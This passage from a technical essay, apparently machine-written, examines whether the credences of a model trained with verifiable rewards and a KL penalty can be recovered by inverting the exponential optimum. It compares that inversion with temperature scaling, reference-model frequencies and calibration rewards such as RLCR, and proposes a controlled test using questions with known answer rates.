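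| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct outputs that mix two tokens. The model trained with β = 0.1 almost never produces these mixed outputs. If the reference model had produced 000 and 020 equally often, the inversion would put the credence in 000 about 0.40 higher than the credence in 020, although both are always correct, so the ratio test clearly fails. The same pattern appeared with eight different reference models.

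When Dymetman let the model see both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model. Training with a small β still collapsed, so limited memory was not the only cause. The reward pushed the policy toward a few correct outputs before it could find the right proportions. Starting from a model trained with a larger β greatly reduced the problem. A developer who wants recoverable credences might therefore lower β gradually, although this has been tried only in the toy example.

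The model has only 21 adjustable parameters, and a modern language model could easily compare two tokens. Dymetman describes the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. But a language model's task is much harder, because it would have to preserve the proportions among an enormous number of correct solutions.

#### When the optimum itself has little variety

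GX-Chen and colleagues, in a paper for ICLR 2026, argue that KL-regularised training can lead to a single dominant output even when it works as intended. A small β magnifies the effect of slight differences in reward. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so if the reference model gave one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, the best policy does too. We therefore can't conclude that training failed just because the tuned model nearly always gives the same solution; we have to compare the solutions' relative frequencies before and after training.

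*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* defines a strategy as a group of outputs that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. It proves that a KL penalty cannot stop one strategy from dominating if its reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β. This follows from the exponential formula. If two strategies start out equally likely and succeed 90% and 80% of the time, then with β = 0.02 the formula gives final odds of 148 to 1 in favor of the first. In principle, the inversion can undo this concentration.

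The paper also reports sudden drops in accuracy late in training, in both Qwen and Phi models and under five training methods, two of which penalised distance from a reference model. The exponential formula does not predict these drops on training questions, because moving toward a more reliable strategy should raise the average reward. But the paper shows the drops on 2026 AIME problems, so they could partly reflect wrong credences on unseen questions. Inverting a checkpoint from before such a drop would be safer than inverting one from after it.

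### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but does not give them new reasoning abilities. Part of their evidence is that the tuned model's solutions were quite predictable, token by token, under the base model. They tested this on only two AIME problems, with 16 outputs from each model per problem.

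The exponential formula puts almost no practical limit on new abilities. A language model gives every possible text some probability, and with β = 0.001 the optimum can multiply that probability by up to e^1000. A solution that the reference model would produce once in 10^100 attempts could become almost certain.

The limit comes from sampling. If a model solves a question once in a thousand attempts and training samples eight outputs at a time, 99.2% of those groups contain no correct output. Every output in such a group earns the same reward, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. After 29 passes through the question, there is still a 79% chance that the model has never sampled a correct answer. The log-ratios would then stay close to zero unless training on other questions changed them, and the inversion would give every answer about the same credence. The model would appear to have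 no idea which answer was right because training had never had a correct output to reward.

#### Counting correct reasoning

A correct final answer can also be a lucky guess. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce a version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They report that RLVR does extend the range of mathematics and programming problems that models can solve, and that it encourages correct reasoning from early in training even though the reward depends only on the answer.

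When k is large, a model can get many problems right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and found a similar pattern in the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains all of the base models' advantage, but they cover few problems.

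The distinction matters for the inversion because a model may lose lucky guesses for a good reason. Suppose it can either reason carefully, with a 90% chance of being right, or guess, with a 0.1% chance. A model trained to the optimum should guess much less often, even though a large sample of its answers would then miss some correct ones that guessing would have produced. A fall in ordinary pass@k could therefore be compatible with the formula, provided the model could not tell in advance which guesses would succeed. This explanation would not apply to a training question the model has learned to recognise, because the reward counts a lucky guess as fully correct.

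#### Longer training and help from a teacher

Other researchers have improved results at large k by changing the training. ProRL (2025), a method for prolonged training, uses a KL penalty, a wide range of tasks and occasional replacement of the reference model. It reports that the tuned model outperformed the base model across many pass@k tests, including on some tasks where the base model always failed. More training can bring each stage closer to its optimum, which would help the inversion, but the inversion would still have to use the last reference model.

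Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address the problem of questions that a model never solves. They sample 256 outputs per question to find the questions at the edge of the model's ability. They fine-tune the model on a stronger teacher model's solutions to about 20 of these questions, then train it with GRPO on questions in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeat this three times.

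Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, this raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The total number of unsolved problems across the five models fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 problems that the base versions had not, but failed to solve 38 that the base versions had.

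Individual models differed widely from the average for ordinary RLVR. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%, but Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%. So narrowing is common but not inevitable, even without a teacher. Qwen3-8B's base version scored 0% on its first attempts at both sets of AIME problems, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish solutions or present answers correctly.

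All these gains are on unseen questions, so they don't show whether any of the runs reached its optimum. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions also affects the choice of reference model, which should be the one saved after the last round of fine-tuning, immediately before GRPO. Suppose there are two possible answers and fine-tuning raises the probability of the right one from 1% to 20%. Comparing the final policy with the original base model would count this increase as an effect of the reward, which would add 0.32 to the recovered credence if β = 0.2.

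## Comparing recovered credences with outcomes and with simpler estimates

Recovered credences can pass every check on the training run and still differ from how often the answers are right. Testing them requires held-out questions with known answers. We can also use these questions to check whether a simpler estimate does as well.

### Scoring credences on new questions

Suppose a developer trains a model with β = 0.2 and tests it on 200 new yes-or-no questions. The reference model was evenly split between yes and no on every question. The tuned model gives its preferred answer 88% of the time on half of the questions and 98% of the time on the other half. The inversion gives credences of 0.7 for the first half and 0.9 for the second. The preferred answer is right on 68 of the first 100 questions and 86 of the second 100.

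The simplest check is to sort the credences into bins and compare the average credence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. The gap is 0.02 in the bin at 0.7 and 0.04 in the bin at 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, which is 0.03 here.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the first group, 68 answers contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each and 32 contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each, for an average of 0.218. The average in the second group is 0.122, so the Brier score for both groups together is 0.170.

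A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only how well the credences rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher credence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

| Estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
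|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's own frequencies (0.88 and 0.98) | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.63 |
| Recovered credences (0.7 and 0.9) | 0.03 | 0.170 | 0.63 |
| 0.77 for every answer | 0 | 0.177 | 0.50 |

The last row uses the overall share of right answers as the credence for every answer. Its ECE is perfect, even though it gives good and bad answers the same credence. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports ECE but does not use it to choose between methods. It relies on the Brier score and on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Both scores depend on how informative the probabilities are as well as how well calibrated they are.

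The tuned model's own frequencies rank the answers as well as the recovered credences do, but their Brier score is worse than that of the constant guess. They are therefore good enough for choosing the 50 least certain answers for a person to check, but not for deciding whether an answer is safe enough to act on, which requires accurate probabilities.

For a fair comparison, every method should score the same answer to each question, because the inversion can favour a different answer from the one the tuned model gives most often. Log loss may be undefined for recovered credences below 0 or above 1, so developers who move these to the nearest allowed value should report how many they moved.

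### How the tuned model's probabilities do without correction

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of when a model's answer frequencies should be calibrated. They define confidence as the most common answer's share of 50 sampled responses. This share estimates π(a) for the top answer, so their definition is the closest to what the inversion uses.

Their argument starts from the loss that pretraining minimises. If a model gives its top answer 70% of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them, the model could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from the top answer whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. To make such an adjustment from the first word, the model has to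 be able to predict, before it starts writing, how often it will end up giving each answer.

The theory therefore predicts calibration for pretrained models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which does not minimise that loss, or when a model reasons its way to an answer it could not have predicted. More than 650 evaluations on two mathematics and two factual question sets broadly agreed with these predictions. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, while many of the tuned models were overconfident.

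The evidence about RLVR in particular is weaker. Their closest comparison of training methods used three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a version trained with DPO, which, unlike RLVR, uses no checker.

Ma and colleagues used a right-or-wrong reward in the GRPO run on Qwen3-8B, where average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They define confidence as the product of the probabilities of an output's tokens. For a 500-token output, a product of 0.98 would require a typical token probability of about 0.99996, which seems implausible for sampled reasoning. The reported figures look more like an average over tokens. Either way, they can't be used in the inversion, which needs the share of outputs that end in a given answer.

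Jin and colleagues used the average log-probability per token. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave clearly higher probabilities to correct responses than to incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. Jin and colleagues also compared four runs with different weights on an entropy bonus, from −0.001, which encourages entropy collapse, to 0.002. The more severe a run's collapse, the more overconfident it was. However, four runs are a small sample, and the researchers compared probability distributions rather than measuring calibration error.

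This pattern would appear even if the inversion worked perfectly. A smaller β lowers entropy and makes the tuned frequencies more overconfident, but doesn't change the underlying credences. Poor calibration before correction is therefore not evidence against the recovered credences.

### Using the reference model's frequencies

The simplest alternative is to use q(a) and ignore the tuned model. The results of Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that q(a) may already be well calibrated for the top answer if the reference model is pretrained and answers directly.

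The reference model's probability, q(a), reflects nothing the model learned from the reward. Suppose half of all villages had more than a thousand inhabitants in 1900, but the share was 70% in mining districts and 30% in farming districts. A reference model that has not learned this connection gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for every village, so its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.25. If training teaches the model to use the district, the recovered credences are 0.7 and 0.3, and the Brier score falls to 0.21. If the reference model had already used the district correctly, the inversion would reproduce q(a) with some added measurement error.

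The frequencies are also less reliable for models that reason. On grade-school mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. If the most common answer appears in 60% of samples and is right 98% of the time, q(a) is too low by 0.38. Since RLVR mostly trains models that reason, a developer would often have to correct q(a) too.

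### Fitting a correction on labelled questions

Another approach is to correct the tuned model's probabilities with temperature scaling. A developer chooses one number, T, on labelled questions and divides each logit by it:

logit c = logit π / T.

A temperature T above 1 moves every probability toward one half. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) traces temperature scaling to 2017 work by Guo and colleagues on neural networks in general. For language models, the probabilities to be corrected can come from several sources. In 2022, for example, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to output "true" or "false" and used the probabilities of those words as a measure of confidence.

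*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators, which decide whether a text breaks a set of rules. Fitting a single number for each model, its temperature, on some of the data cut the calibration error on the rest by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so these models were all overconfident.

Temperature scaling can't change the order of the probabilities, so it can't improve AUROC or correct a model that prefers the wrong answer. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that higher temperatures improved the calibration of one model, Gemma-31B, on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another, but didn't change its wrong verdicts.

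The method's usefulness after RLVR therefore depends on how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* measured the average probability of the tokens in an RLVR model's final answer, after the model had reasoned. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the calibration error was 0.36 but the AUROC was 0.72. A fitted correction could turn these averages into reasonable probabilities that the answers are right. In a separate run on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance, so a correction could add little.

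In an extreme case, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature to the confidence that an RLVR model stated in words on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The best value was about 47.9, which turns a stated confidence of 0.9 into 0.51. The model's stated confidences ranged from 0.5 to 1, and the correction moved them all to between 0.50 and 0.62. This removed the overconfidence but left the confidences nearly constant.

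*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* addresses such limits by adapting the model and fitting the calibration together. One part of its objective discourages overconfidence, while another preserves the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Because the method changes the model as well as correcting its outputs, it is a less direct alternative to the inversion.

#### What the inversion adds

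If every question has two answers and an even start, the inversion is also a fixed adjustment of π(a) that preserves the order. It then has the same AUROC as the uncorrected frequencies, and a fitted temperature can come close to it. The inversion gains an advantage when the starting probabilities differ, because it subtracts logit q. The following table assumes that training reached the optimum at β = 0.2 and that the developer chose T = 2.36, which is right for the second row:

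| Starting probability | True credence | Tuned probability | With temperature scaling | With the inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 73% | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 88% | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 98% | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 65% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 97% | 0.81 | 0.7 |

No single temperature can correct both of the last two rows, because they have the same credence but different starting probabilities. More flexible corrections that use only π(a) can't correct both either, since an answer at 97% might have had a high credence or only a high starting probability.

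A developer with labels could give the fitted correction the same information by including both logits:

c = 1/2 + x·logit π − y·logit q,

where x and y are whatever values fit the labels best. This is a stronger rival than temperature scaling, and it also tests the theory. If training reached the textbook optimum, x and y should both equal β/2. If x and y differ clearly, the formula is wrong for that run even if the fitted credences happen to be well calibrated.

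Another advantage of the inversion is that it needs no labels when β is known. This matters little if a thousand labelled questions of the right kind are available, but it could matter a great deal in a subject where each label requires an expert or an experiment.

### Rewarding an accurate stated probability

Developers can also train a model to state its probability of being right. This requires a reward that the model can't increase by exaggerating. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true chance. For the Brier score, suppose the true chance is p and the model states s. The expected penalty is

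p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on s, and it is zero when s = p.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the right-or-wrong reward, and calls this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). One might worry that a model would give answers it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, to avoid the penalty. But the expected reward is

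p − p(1 − p) − (s − p)² = p² − (s − p)².

An honest model therefore earns p² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Log loss doesn't have this property because it has no upper limit. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0 confidence would earn 0.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and about 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed so that the model would often be uncertain. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with a second language model trained on labels to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The last column gives the average over six other question sets.

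| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, though its calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. In the mathematics run, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. So a correction learned from labels can match a new reward on familiar questions if it uses more information than a single probability.

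The stated confidences can be inconsistent with each other. When the RLCR model gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, the confidences it stated for them added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on other question sets. The inversion always produces credences that add up to 1, but they can still be wrong.

#### The effect of the training algorithm

Even a proper scoring rule can fail if the training algorithm distorts it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied questions whose outcomes are partly random. The model gave a probability that the outcome would be "yes", and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the observed outcome, rather than 1 for being right. This log-likelihood reward doesn't encourage wrong answers here because the model does not also choose an answer.

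Their first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories. Each category had a rate of "yes" outcomes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each question's outcome was drawn at random using its category's rate. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers to choose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category.

In the second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B on real data from CRISPR experiments, which disable or alter individual genes. The model had to predict whether perturbing one gene would strongly affect a particular feature of the cell. They tested it on genes whose perturbations they had kept out of training.

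| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic data | AUROC, synthetic data | ECE, CRISPR data | AUROC, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without standard-deviation division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO and PPO are other reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. On the synthetic data, the model trained with ordinary GRPO gave a probability of 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every other category. This explains the size of its error, because rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 are on average 0.25 from the nearer end, so answers of 0.01 or 0.99 are off by about 0.24 on average. Accuracy was 75% for all four algorithms because the trained models gave the same outcomes the higher probability.

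These results are strong evidence that the division can ruin the calibration of a *stated* probability. They do not show that removing the division would calibrate the frequencies of a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and those frequencies would still need the inversion. They do support using an algorithm without the division for any run from which someone hopes to recover credences.

#### Objections and improvements from 2026

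Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. In an overconfident model, raising the probability of correct outputs also raises confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their proof assumes that confidence is an average over the model's outputs and is positively correlated with correctness. It shows that the two goals can conflict during training, which is compatible with the RLCR result that a single policy is best for both in the end.

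Their alternative, DCPO, gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards, each applied only to its own part of the text. The target for the confidence combines the correctness of that answer with the success rate across all attempts at the question, which varies less than the correctness of a single answer. For Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO cut the ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO and was 4.3% higher than RLCR's.

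The loss in accuracy may depend on details of the training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the DeepScaleR collection. Average accuracy across their mathematics benchmarks was 64.2% with RLVR, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO, so RLCR did not reduce accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also object that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model tries, and that the update for each value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model almost always states 0.95, it will rarely be rewarded for stating 0.3, even when 0.3 would earn more. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many answers were wrong. During RLCR training, the calibration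 error fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model mainly shifted between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To address this, they fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between its outcome and the question's success rate. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.7 for those and 0.2 for the other 30, so the targets average 0.4, the success rate. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model learns to use the whole scale. The fine-tuning lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. It also improved calibration and ranking for the four other methods they tried.

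*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues against sampling a confidence as text. If the right value is 0.7 and the model states 0.6 or 0.8 at random, the average squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always stated 0.7. The paper's method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and uses the probability of one relative to the other as the confidence. Because this number isn't sampled, training can adjust it directly to reduce the squared error. The paper reports that CREDO has better accuracy and calibration than competing methods in mathematics and programming.

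*Reaching Beyond the Mode* comes closest to producing the full set of credences that the inversion returns. It trains a model to list several answers in one response, with a confidence for each, and penalises the average squared error over the list. When only one answer can be right, another reward keeps the total confidence at or below 1. On a medical diagnosis task with three answers per case, the lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by an RLCR model. But the first answer listed was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer.

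All these methods require new training and many labelled questions. They are good choices for a developer who is about to train a model, but they can't recover the credences of a model that someone else has already trained, which the inversion could do if it works.

### A test of the inversion

A brief search found no published test of the full inversion on a model trained with RLVR, though one may exist. There is published work on the formula itself. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a right-or-wrong reward on a single question, the log-odds of a correct output rise by exactly 1/β at the optimum. Brantley and colleagues use the same optimum to design a training method. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a similar exponential formula to infer from behaviour how much an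 agent values each situation, rather than how likely it thinks an answer is.

Most existing runs are unsuitable for a test. The RLCR experiments, for example, used no KL penalty, so they have no configured β. A decisive test would need a new run, and the 20 categories of Bereket and Leskovec are a good model for its design.

#### Questions with known rates

The experimenter would create classes of yes-or-no questions, such as questions about invented villages in invented districts, and choose a probability of "yes" for each class. The right answer to each question would be drawn at random with that probability. Each question would use a new village name, so the model could not memorise individual answers, and the class would be its only useful clue. The experimenter would know the exact probability for each class, which is almost never true of real questions.

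The starting probabilities should vary independently of the rates. Otherwise, a temperature fitted to the tuned probabilities might do as well as the inversion for reasons that would not apply elsewhere. Before reinforcement learning, the experimenter could fine-tune the model to say "yes" 20% of the time in some classes, 50% in others and 80% in the rest, with high and low rates in each group. This fine-tuned model would be the reference model.

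#### Training at several values of beta

The reward would be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm would subtract the KL penalty from the reward, as in the textbook objective, and would not divide by the standard deviation. Each run would keep the same reference model and continue until the probabilities stopped changing. For classes that start at 50%, the formula predicts these final probabilities for the likelier answer:

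| Known rate | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 62% | 73% |
| 0.70 | 69% | 88% | 98.2% |
| 0.90 | 83% | 98.2% | 99.97% |

If the inversion works, it should recover the same rate from every column, using the configured β each time. The model would answer in one token, so the experimenter could read the probabilities directly, even the 0.03% in the bottom right corner, instead of estimating them from samples.

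A sensible first test would use a table of adjustable numbers, as Bereket and Leskovec did, because a table can always represent the best policy exactly. If the method worked on the table but failed on a real language model, the fault would probably lie in the network or its training rather than the algebra. An additional run with ordinary GRPO would serve as a control. The textbook inversion should give the wrong rates for that run, and the formula for GRPO's own optimum should do better.

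#### Comparing the rivals

The experimenter would then create new questions in the same classes and compare five sets of credences:

- the inversion with the configured β and no labels
- the reference model's frequencies
- the tuned frequencies with a fitted temperature
- a fitted correction that uses both the tuned and the reference probabilities
- the confidence stated by a model trained with RLCR on the same questions

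The fitted methods should all receive the same labelled questions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses a suitable procedure, which splits the questions in half at random 20 times, draws the same number of labels for every method from one half, and scores the methods on the other half. Repeating this with 30, 100 and 1,000 labels would show how many labels the inversion saves.

Scoring is much more precise when the rates are known. Suppose the rate is 0.7 and a method returns 0.75. Its expected Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than if it had returned 0.7, and because outcomes vary randomly, detecting that difference would take about 1,300 questions. Comparing each credence with the known rate shows the 0.05 error immediately.

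The inversion would pass if its credences matched the known rates, to within measurement error, at every β and from every starting probability. If they matched only after β was fitted to the labels, the exponential formula would have the right shape, but the method would need labels. If a temperature fitted to 30 labels did equally well, few people would have a reason to use the inversion. RLCR would be hard to beat on accuracy alone, since Bereket and Leskovec's best algorithms, which used a reward for stated probabilities, reached an error of 0.002 on similar questions.

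Success with invented villages would not show that the inversion works for models that reason at length about real questions. A second stage could test this by letting the model reason before answering ordinary factual questions. The rates for these questions are unknown, so the test would have to use the Brier score instead. Failure in the first stage would be more conclusive than success, because the conditions there are about as favourable to the inversion as they could be.
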